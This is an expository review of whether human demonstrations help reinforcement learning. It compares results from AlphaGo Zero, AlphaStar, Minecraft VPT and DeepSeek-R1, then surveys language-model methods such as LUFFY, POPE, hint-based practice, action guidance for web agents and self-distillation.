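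Repetition helps to rule out a slip. Suppose an agent starts out 10% confident that the wall matters, perhaps because it hides a switch. The person would always go to the wall if it matters, and would wander over by accident 5% of the time if it doesn't. After one recording with the detour, the agent is 69% confident that the wall matters, and after two, 98%.

If the agent also allows a 5% chance that this person always walks past the wall out of habit, two recordings give only 68% confidence, and more recordings of the same person never raise it above 69%. One recording each of two different people taking the detour gives 92% if their habits are independent. Overimitation makes that assumption doubtful, because one person may have learned the detour by watching the other.

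The agent can test whether the detour is needed by copying the whole route until it has earned the reward and then leaving the detour out. If it still succeeds, the detour was unnecessary. Leaving it out from the start would be riskier in a sparse-reward task, because the agent could not tell whether a failure came from skipping the detour or from some other mistake.

This test shows only whether the detour is needed to earn the reward. A teacher who loops over orange tiles may want to show that they are safe, even though the agent can earn the reward without the loop. The agent should then leave the loop out of its policy but remember that the tiles are safe, since it may need to cross them when the task changes.

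## Large systems trained with and without human examples

Developers of some large systems have tested the value of their human data by training one version with it and another without. The results range from a Go program that played better without human games to a Minecraft agent that learned almost nothing without human videos. These systems mostly use human data on the behavioural reading, to provide a starting policy and sometimes to keep the agent's actions close to human ones as training continues.

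### Go

The first AlphaGo programs learned to predict the moves of human experts before they improved through play against themselves. DeepMind (2017) then announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a cycle:

1. A neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who will win.
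2. A search program uses those suggestions to look ahead, with 1,600 simulations per move, and usually finds stronger moves than the network alone.
3. The program plays both sides of a game this way. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1.
4. The network trains to match the search program's moves and to predict the winner.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That score doesn't isolate the effect of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points to AlphaGo's rating, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning 75% of games.

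Silver and colleagues therefore trained a network of the same design on games between human amateurs. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. Yet the self-play program beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. (The paper's text also credits the human-trained network with better predictions of who won the professional games, but its table of errors shows the opposite.)

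The human-trained network never practised, so this test compares imitation with practice. AlphaGo Master did both, so it is a better guide to their combined effect. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost to a larger, longer-trained version of AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. However, Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and an older way of evaluating positions, either of which could have held it back. There is strong evidence that Go programs can do without human games, but only weak evidence that human games harm them.

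### StarCraft

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build units and command them in real time. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and receives a reward only for the final result. In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, presented AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8% of human players. It used 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, in three ways:

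- The agent started practice as a clone of those players.
- During practice, it paid a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from the clone's.
- In some games, it earned extra rewards for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units.

The researchers tested these uses in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up.

| Use of human data | Rating |
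|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Clone, without practice | 936 |
| Clone as the starting point for practice | 1,020 |
| Starting point and penalty | 1,400 |
| Starting point, penalty and strategy rewards | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418, so the agent trained without human data was weaker than that opponent. When training started from the clone, practice added only 84 points. Most of the improvement over the clone came from keeping the human influence throughout training.

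Vinyals and colleagues explain this with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Its first attempts to use aircraft will lose games, so it stops trying, even though skilled use of aircraft might win more. The penalty and the strategy rewards make the agent keep practising such alternatives. Permanently encouraging an agent to imitate demonstrations can also limit its performance, as POfD's results on simpler movement tasks suggested. Each test ran for at most 10 billion steps, so the agent without human data might have improved with more practice.

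### Minecraft

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft within ten minutes. A proficient player usually needs more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. The internet has many videos of people playing Minecraft, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. The researchers dealt with this in four steps:

1. They paid people to play and recorded their key presses and mouse movements.
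2. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a model that infers an action from the video before and after it. It identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy.
3. They used the model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and cloned a policy from the result.
4. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe and a penalty for departing from the clone.

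An agent that started from scratch received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, which is usually the first step. Breaking off a log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. If a random player attacks half the time, its chance of attacking 60 times in a row is one in 2⁶⁰. Even if it faced a tree for all 14 billion frames of training, its chance of getting a single log would be less than one in 80 million.

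The agent that started from the clone learned every step up to making a furnace, but not how to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues then trained the clone further on videos of the early part of the game before starting reinforcement learning. The resulting agent mined diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal mined diamonds 15% of the time and made the pickaxe 12% of the time.

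The clone played poorly. A larger version made one crafting table about every five hours, compared with one every 11 minutes for the paid players, but this was still often enough for the reward to reinforce the behaviour. Without the penalty, the agent learned to make only the first few items, probably because it forgot later skills while practising the earlier ones.

These results depend partly on the controls. Baker and colleagues had the agent use a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second so that it could learn from ordinary videos. Replacing the 60 attack actions with a single "chop" command would remove much of the search without any demonstration.

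### Mathematical reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained two language models to solve problems whose answers a program can check. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining on general text to reinforcement learning. It received rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, but no worked examples.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm calculated the advantage of each answer from its reward r:

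A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If only one of the 16 answers is correct and the format rewards are all equal, the correct answer has an advantage of 3.9 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26, so training makes the correct answer more likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

The model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high school mathematics competition, before this training and 77.9% after it. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer, but if it solves the question once in a million attempts, only one group in 62,500 contains one.

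R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training its second model, R1, on a few thousand worked examples. Most of their content came from R1-Zero, not from people. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct answers, and human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The paper describes the motive as "primarily product-driven", because users prefer reasoning in one language and in the first person.

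The table compares R1-Zero with three stages of R1's training. The final R1 also had about 800,000 further examples and training on human preferences.

| Test | R1-Zero: practice only | R1: first examples only | R1: first examples, then practice | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
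| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

The first examples greatly improved how well the model followed instructions, and further practice hardly changed this. Even after practice, the model was no better than R1-Zero at mathematics or science. It was better at programming, scoring 30% on the hardest problems after practice, compared with 17% for R1-Zero. Readability is unlikely to explain this gain, since success in programming depends on whether the code works.

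R1's lower mathematics scores don't prove that the examples limited what it could discover, because the two models' training also differed in other ways. R1-Zero trained for about 101,000 hours of processor time, compared with 41,000 for all of R1's training. Late in training, DeepSeek let R1-Zero write answers twice as long, and its scores jumped. R1 was also rewarded for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced programming performance in a test on a smaller model.

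*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the initial examples as protection against unstable training, mixed languages and repetitive loops. R1-Zero did mix languages, but it improved greatly over 10,400 training steps, which suggests that training doesn't need examples to be stable.

### Late rewards and rare rewards

A reward that comes only at the end of a task can still be frequent. In Go, every game has a winner, so a beginner who plays an equally bad opponent wins half the time. A similar rule would make the corridor much easier. Suppose two agents choose at random and the reward goes to whichever passes more junctions before making a mistake. They tie in one-third of races, so the other two-thirds produce a reward, even though almost no agent reaches the end. As the agents improve, each has to get further to win, so the reward continues to encourage progress.

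A pretrained language model that already solves some problems can also find rewards without further help. The Minecraft agent had neither an equal opponent nor useful pretraining, and it failed without human data. So human data seems necessary only when the learner can't find rewards by itself.

In StarCraft, training against an equal opponent is not always enough. Frequent wins teach an agent to improve its current strategy, but they may not lead it to a better one that loses many games at first. Draws may also be common between beginners who can't destroy each other's bases, and a draw earns no reward. Unlike AlphaStar, the Go program could also search ahead, using the exact rules to examine moves before playing them.

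Comparisons within a single project test the pattern better because fewer things change. In Minecraft, reinforcement learning could not teach smelting to a behaviour-cloned model that almost never smelted, but it succeeded after the model had trained further on human videos. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning failed to improve two smaller models on AIME problems, and attributed this to their limited capacity. But it also reported success with Qwen2-Math-7B, which is about as small as one of the two. Its mathematical pretraining may have made correct answers frequent enough to learn from. For problems that a model never solves, researchers have tried adding human solutions to training.

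Even when a learner can find rewards, good examples may improve it more than its own practice does. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 47.0% of AIME 2024 problems. Another model of that size, trained only on roughly 800,000 examples from R1's development, solved 72.6%. Those examples came mostly from a stronger model, so the comparison shows the value of a skilled demonstrator but not of a human one.

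### Human knowledge in the version without examples

AlphaGo Zero used no human games at any stage, though its designers gave it the rules and the symmetries of the board. R1-Zero is a less complete test of learning without human examples. It was given no worked examples after pretraining, but it had already read some in the 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages and books used to pretrain it. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text included a great deal of mathematical reasoning, and that the model could therefore already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

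The pretraining text also included answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether R1-Zero's success depended on exposure to earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model. After about 10,000 training steps, it solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for a version that its developers had trained to follow instructions. It could still have learned its methods from human writing, though not from reasoning models.

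## Language models given human solutions as targets or as hints

A pretrained language model may fail every attempt at a hard problem. If a person has written a solution, developers can train the model to reproduce it, or they can show the model the opening as a hint and reward it for finishing correctly.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

A program that checks mathematics usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, however good the reasoning was. The algorithm that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on this kind of reward is called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). A simpler version leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the advantage of an attempt is

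A = r − mean reward of the group

If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8. The success has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has an advantage of −1/8, so training makes the correct answer more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Models often fail every attempt at a problem. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard training set. For more than half of the problems, none of the attempts reached the correct answer.

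They first tried two remedies that needed no human solutions. Rewarding the model for more varied word choices made its output increasingly random and didn't make more hard problems solvable. Adding easier problems, in the hope that skills would carry over, lowered performance on the hard ones. After training on 256 hard problems alone, the model solved them in 13.6% of attempts. Adding 256 easy problems reduced this to 8.2%, and adding about 1,000 reduced it to 2.2%. Training kept improving the model on problems where it already earned rewards, at the expense of the rest, an effect known as ray interference.

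### Solutions as targets

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning for text. It raises the probability of each token in the solution, given the question and the tokens before it.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, combined imitation with practice in a method called LUFFY. It groups an expert's solution with seven of the model's own attempts and treats it as if the model had written it. If all seven attempts fail, the expert's solution has an advantage of 7/8, so the model imitates it. If four succeed, five of the eight rewards are 1, and the expert's solution has an advantage of 3/8, the same as each of the model's own successes. If all seven succeed, the advantages are zero. The model therefore imitates the expert less on questions it answers correctly more often, much as the Q-filter for robots removes imitation state by state.

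This was not enough on its own, because the model mostly learned the parts of the expert's solution that it was already likely to write. If the model gives a token probability p, the size of the update is at most proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 50%, but only 0.0099 for one with a probability of 1%. LUFFY multiplies the update by

0.1 / (p + 0.1)²

which changes the two figures to 0.069 and 0.082. An unfamiliar step then counts slightly more than a familiar one.

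Yan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 45,000 problems, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 rather than by people. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests and three tests in other subjects.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Practice alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then practice | 48.2 | 44.8 |
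| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

On these figures, LUFFY beats fine-tuning followed by practice, and fine-tuning damages the model's performance in other subjects. A later check overturned both conclusions. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces LUFFY's apparent lead to software bugs that had weakened the fine-tuned models. With the bugs fixed, fine-tuning alone averaged 52.2 in mathematics, against 46.3 for LUFFY. Fine-tuning followed by practice reached 57.0, the best of all the methods compared, and 59.9 in other subjects, where only one method did better. (LUFFY's average is lower here than in its own paper, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.)

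One of LUFFY's results still holds after the correction. When a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on problems that were hard for it, its rewards collapsed to zero with practice alone but rose steadily with LUFFY. Expert solutions clearly helped there, though simple fine-tuning might have helped as much.

A model can also imitate an expert selectively. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that much of an expert's text is a matter of style, and that copying all of it reduces the variety of the model's attempts. Their method mixes the probabilities of a stronger model, the expert, into the learner's own. The expert's share is H/γ, capped at 1, where H is the learner's uncertainty about the next token and γ is a threshold. With a threshold of 2, an uncertainty of 0.5 gives the expert a share of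 25%, and an uncertainty of 2 or more gives it 100%.

Human solutions can also be used as a source of reward. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) uses one reference solution per task to reward partial progress, segment by segment. On extremely hard mathematics problems, rewarding the model only for correct answers produced no improvement, but the segment rewards improved it when it could write longer answers.

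### Solutions as hints

POPE, short for privileged on-policy exploration, never trains the model to reproduce the human solution. It puts the opening of the solution in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from there, and trains only on what the model writes next. The procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers cut the solution at a few evenly spaced points and ask the untrained model to continue from each one.
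2. They keep the shortest opening from which the model reaches the correct answer at least once. If none works, they choose a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. The model practises on an equal mix of guided problems, which include the opening, and the same problems without it.

A longer opening would help the model earn more rewards but leave it less to work out. POPE resembles starting an agent from a recorded state, except that the model has to understand the hint to benefit from it.

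Qu and colleagues counted a problem as hard if the model failed in all 128 attempts, each with room for about 32,000 tokens. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time would still have a 28% chance of passing this filter, and when the researchers retested the untrained model, it succeeded in 0.6% of attempts. These rare successes help explain why practice without hints made some progress.

The table shows results on these training problems and on two 2025 competitions, AIME and HMMT. The figures are single-attempt success rates, except in the second column.

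| Training | Hard problems | Hard problems, at least one success in 16 | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Practice on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| The same, with hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the opening and the model's own successful ending | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
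| Practice on hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| The same, with hints | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Practice on hard and about 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| The same, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Qu and colleagues highlight a score of just over 58% on AIME, compared with 48% for the untrained model. Most of that gain came from the easy problems, since the same training without hints reached 57%. Hints helped more on HMMT, which is harder, and most on the hard problems, where they almost eliminated the harm that training on easy problems did to single-attempt success. Each competition has only about 30 questions, so gains of one or two points on AIME or HMMT mean little.

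Training directly on the human solutions lowered the AIME score from 48% to 34%, and reinforcement learning afterwards did almost no better on the hard problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY with human solutions, but could not get it to train stably. They explain that human solutions are written in a very different style from the model's own reasoning. After several passes, the model memorises the solutions and stops exploring. If training ends earlier, the model can't reliably write in either style.

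Fine-tuning did succeed in the corrected LUFFY comparison, but with very different demonstrations. LUFFY used 45,000 solutions written by a reasoning model, while POPE used human solutions to a few hundred problems. The difference in results could be due to who wrote the solutions or how many there were, and neither study separates the two.

### How skill carries over to problems without hints

Practising with hints can help a model even on tests where it gets none. The corridor with twenty junctions illustrates Qu and colleagues' explanation. Suppose a hint always takes the agent to junction 12, and the agent learns the remaining nine turns from there. Starting from the entrance, it now has to guess only the first eleven turns, so its chance of success rises from about one in a million to one in 2,048. Once it succeeds, it can learn those turns too.

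A reasoning model has a further advantage because it often goes back to check earlier steps and tries another route. When it does this with a hint, it practises from points near the start of the problem that it could also reach without the hint. Attempts with and without hints then overlap, so what the model learns from one kind helps with the other.

The researchers tested this by telling the model to use the hint without restating, paraphrasing or referring to it. The trained model then solved more problems with the hint and fewer without it. Its unguided solutions also stopped resembling the guided ones, whereas under the original instruction they had reused some of the same ideas. This is good evidence that revisiting the hint matters, although the new instruction may have changed the model's writing in other ways.

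Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, studied a similar method, PrefixRL, that uses several openings of different lengths for each problem. They prove that practising on a mix of guided and original problems doesn't change which policy is best on the original ones. The two goals don't conflict because a policy that solves a problem by the recorded route can also finish from any point along it. The proof assumes that the recorded solutions are correct and that the model could learn to produce them. Human solutions may not meet the second condition, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.

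In PrefixRL's main experiments, the researchers got the solutions by sampling the model's own answers to each hard problem until one was correct. Reinforcement learning from the openings of these solutions reached the same reward twice as fast as fine-tuning on the solutions before reinforcement learning, even after counting the compute used to find them. It also more than tripled the final accuracy on the training problems. Setlur and colleagues note that fine-tuning would need many more solutions to avoid narrowing the model's exploration, which fits the difference between the LUFFY and POPE results.

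For five example problems, the researchers measured how often the model succeeded as the opening it was given got longer. Success stayed near zero until the opening reached a key step, such as the use of a particular lemma, and then rose sharply. On these problems, at least, the model mostly lacked one idea and could do much of the rest, so using the opening was closer to learning how a task works than to copying a sequence of actions.

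Setlur and colleagues also tested openings that used an inferior strategy. The model learned to abandon that strategy, using less computation than ordinary practice needed. They suggest that more frequent rewards helped it learn the strategy's flaws. A poor hint is less dangerous here than a wrong turn in the corridor, because a model can usually reject something it has already written. But these strategies came from solutions that still reached the right answer, so the result doesn't show what happens when a hint is wrong.

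### Hints that become a crutch

Training with hints does not always improve a model's performance without them. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, examined QuestA, which adds the first half of the solution to each training question. When they removed the hint, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell even on the training problems, by 27% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 11% for one with 4 billion. *Teach to Learn* (2026) also reports strong improvement during training but limited improvement in tests. POPE reduces this risk by using short hints and giving the model the question without a hint half the time.

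A designer can also choose hints by how much they help the model learn to answer without them. Suppose a hint leads the model to write a correct answer that begins "By the lemma above". The model would almost never begin that way without the hint, so training on the answer is unlikely to help it when the hint is absent. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate hint-writer, which earns more reward when the model could plausibly have written the successful answers without the hint.

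Le and colleagues try to preserve the hint's effect inside the model. They train a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards what it would be with a hint, and add it whenever the model answers a question. The vector has to capture what hinted reasoning has in common across problems, because it can't contain the solution to a new one. It improved the average chance of at least one success in eight attempts by 2% to 3% for two Qwen models, far less than was lost when the hints were removed.

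Hints can make better use of a few solutions than imitation does. *H²R* (2026) breaks problems into smaller questions and uses solutions to those as hints. It reports better results with this method than with fine-tuning on the same 105 problems, for every model and benchmark tested. On one test, hints written by a language model raised accuracy from 30.4% to 39.1%, and expert-written hints raised it to 45.7%. The test had only 46 problems, so the gains are four and seven more correct answers.

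### Recorded actions for agents

A language model that browses the web or uses a computer faces a longer task, and people using computers leave records of what they clicked and typed but not of why. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* describes ActGuide-RL, which turns such records into plans for an agent that answers questions by searching the web:

1. The agent makes a group of attempts without help.
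2. If they all fail, the system looks for the smallest number of recorded actions that leads to a success when the agent sees them in its prompt.
3. The agent trains on both kinds of attempt. For the guided ones, the update corrects for how likely the agent would have been to write the same thing without the plan.

The table shows the percentage of tasks a 4-billion-parameter model solved on four search tests, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The fine-tuning data came from a larger search agent and included that agent's reasoning.

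| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench | BrowseComp-ZH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice alone | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 15.3 | 81.3 |
| Practice with action guidance | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 20.4 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then practice | 36.9 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 26.3 | 76.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then practice with guidance | 40.8 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 77.4 |

Guidance worked much better than practice alone. Guidance and fine-tuning followed by practice each did better on two of the four search tests, so imitation did about as well as guidance on the task itself. The fine-tuned models were worse at following instructions, but the guided model lost none of that ability. Guidance also required only the expert's actions, which are much easier to collect than the expert's reasoning.

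When the system gave guidance on every question, including those the agent could already solve, the agent's scores fell to 24.3% on GAIA and 19.0% on XBench. *Agent-G²* (2026) points out that too much guidance can remove the learning signal. If a hint makes all eight attempts succeed, the group's mean reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, just as when all eight fail.

The ActGuide-RL experiments also tested demonstrator error by inserting irrelevant actions at random. These made little difference when they were 10% of the record, but at 20% the GAIA score fell from 35.9% to 29.1%. Random additions are relatively easy to ignore, but the experiments didn't cover consistent errors, such as always searching for the wrong name, which would produce a plan that looks coherent.

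The demonstrator can also be a model. When a visual agent fails every attempt at a problem, *Beacon* (2026) has a stronger model solve it. It checks the answer, since the stronger model may also be wrong, and then turns the important steps into a hint that leaves the answer out.

### A model as its own teacher

Hint-based practice still needs a program to check the answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use demonstrations when no such reward exists. Their method uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the question q, while the teacher also sees a demonstration c. The student writes an answer, and the teacher's probabilities show how the demonstration would have changed it. The reward for an answer a is

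log π(a|q,c) − log π(a|q)

Suppose the model has to choose between two software tools. The student picks the right one 20% of the time and the wrong one 80% of the time. After reading the demonstration, the teacher gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The reward is then log(0.9/0.2), or 1.50, for the right tool and log(0.1/0.8), or −2.08, for the wrong one. Training shifts the student towards the right tool until its probabilities match the teacher's, when both rewards are zero. For a longer answer, the reward is the sum over its tokens, so the student gets a signal at every step.

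This has the form of inverse reinforcement learning, but it relies on the language model to infer what the demonstrator intended, so it doesn't need an explicit model of the person. Training on this reward is equivalent to reducing one form of KL divergence between student and teacher, but Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with the opposite form, so the link to the reward is looser in practice.

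The method assumes that the teacher, which is the model given the demonstration, behaves like the best policy that the student could reach in its next update. This requires the teacher to be nearly always right and to stay close to the student's usual way of writing. On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of problems without demonstrations and 100% with them. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a fine-tuned model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26.

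In one experiment, a reasoning model learned to answer medical questions from examples that contained no reasoning. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%, because it imitated the short examples. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and preserved most of the response length. In another experiment, a model learned about events that happened after its original training. The self-distilled model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for the fine-tuned model. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. Self-distillation also preserved earlier skills better when a model learned three tasks in turn, but it took about four times as long to train as fine-tuning.

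The assumption fails when the model can't use an example well. Self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it did four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. It also worked poorly when the model had to change its style completely, for instance by learning to write out its reasoning for the first time.

Later results were less favourable. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on tool use and three sets of science questions. The table gives average accuracy. In the paper's own variant, the teacher scores the demonstrated answer instead of the student's attempt. If the demonstration uses "large" and the teacher gives "big" almost the same probability, the student learns that both are acceptable.

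| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Zhu and colleagues' variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.6% | 68.9% | 66.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.9% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0% | 70.5% | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5% | 71.2% | 69.0% | 72.6% |

Plain imitation beat self-distillation with all four models. The models' small size could explain the first two results but not the Llama result, where self-distillation left the model worse than before. But after training on tool use, self-distillation preserved general abilities better than fine-tuning in three of the four models, so there is better evidence that it reduces forgetting than that it improves learning.

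### When the teacher knows too much

Seeing a solution helps a model solve the problem but doesn't necessarily make it better at teaching it. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small model continued partial answers that had gone wrong. It reached the correct answer in 77% of cases when shown the solution and 37% without it. When shown an unrelated solution, it reached the correct answer in 32% of cases, so the benefit came from the solution's content.

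The student can't learn all of that advantage. Suppose a type of problem needs one method half the time and another method the other half, and nothing in the question shows which. The teacher is certain each time because it reads the solution. The student can best match the teacher by giving each method a 50% probability. It then guesses, when it might have done better to try one method and check the result.

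The teacher's advice may also add little to what a capable student already does. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether a model chose better ways to continue from a mistake when it could see the solution. Seeing it raised the later success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 57.4% to 63.1%. The rate rose by less than a percentage point for a 4-billion-parameter model and fell by about a point for an 8-billion-parameter model. Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found that gains increased with model size. The results may differ because recovering from an error in mathematics depends less on understanding an example.

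Reasoning models can even get worse. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) cites a relative loss of up to 17%. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse whether its teacher saw the full solution, only the answer, or an unrelated solution. Shenfeld and colleagues used the same model in their successful medical experiment, so the outcome seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

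Students also pick up the teacher's habits. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students referred to "the given solution" in tests that gave them only the question. Shenfeld and colleagues saw similar phrases and mostly removed them by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training. Copying these phrases is like copying the walk to the far wall, and is much less harmful than copying a mistake.

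Suppose the demonstration in the tool example is wrong. The student picks the right tool 80% of the time, but the teacher follows the demonstration and assigns that tool a probability of only 10%. The right choice then receives a reward of −2.08. With no other source of reward, the student would learn the demonstrator's error. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left noisy ones to future work.

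A sparse reward can prevent this if the designer uses it to select the answers the student learns from. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) uses the reward this way with general advice, such as to look for symmetry in the problem. The model attempts problems with the advice, and only its correct answers become training examples for the model without the advice. Bad advice then wastes attempts but doesn't become a target. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved average accuracy by 5% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It brought no improvement for a 4-billion-parameter model, where the advice had not helped the untrained model solve a wider range of problems.
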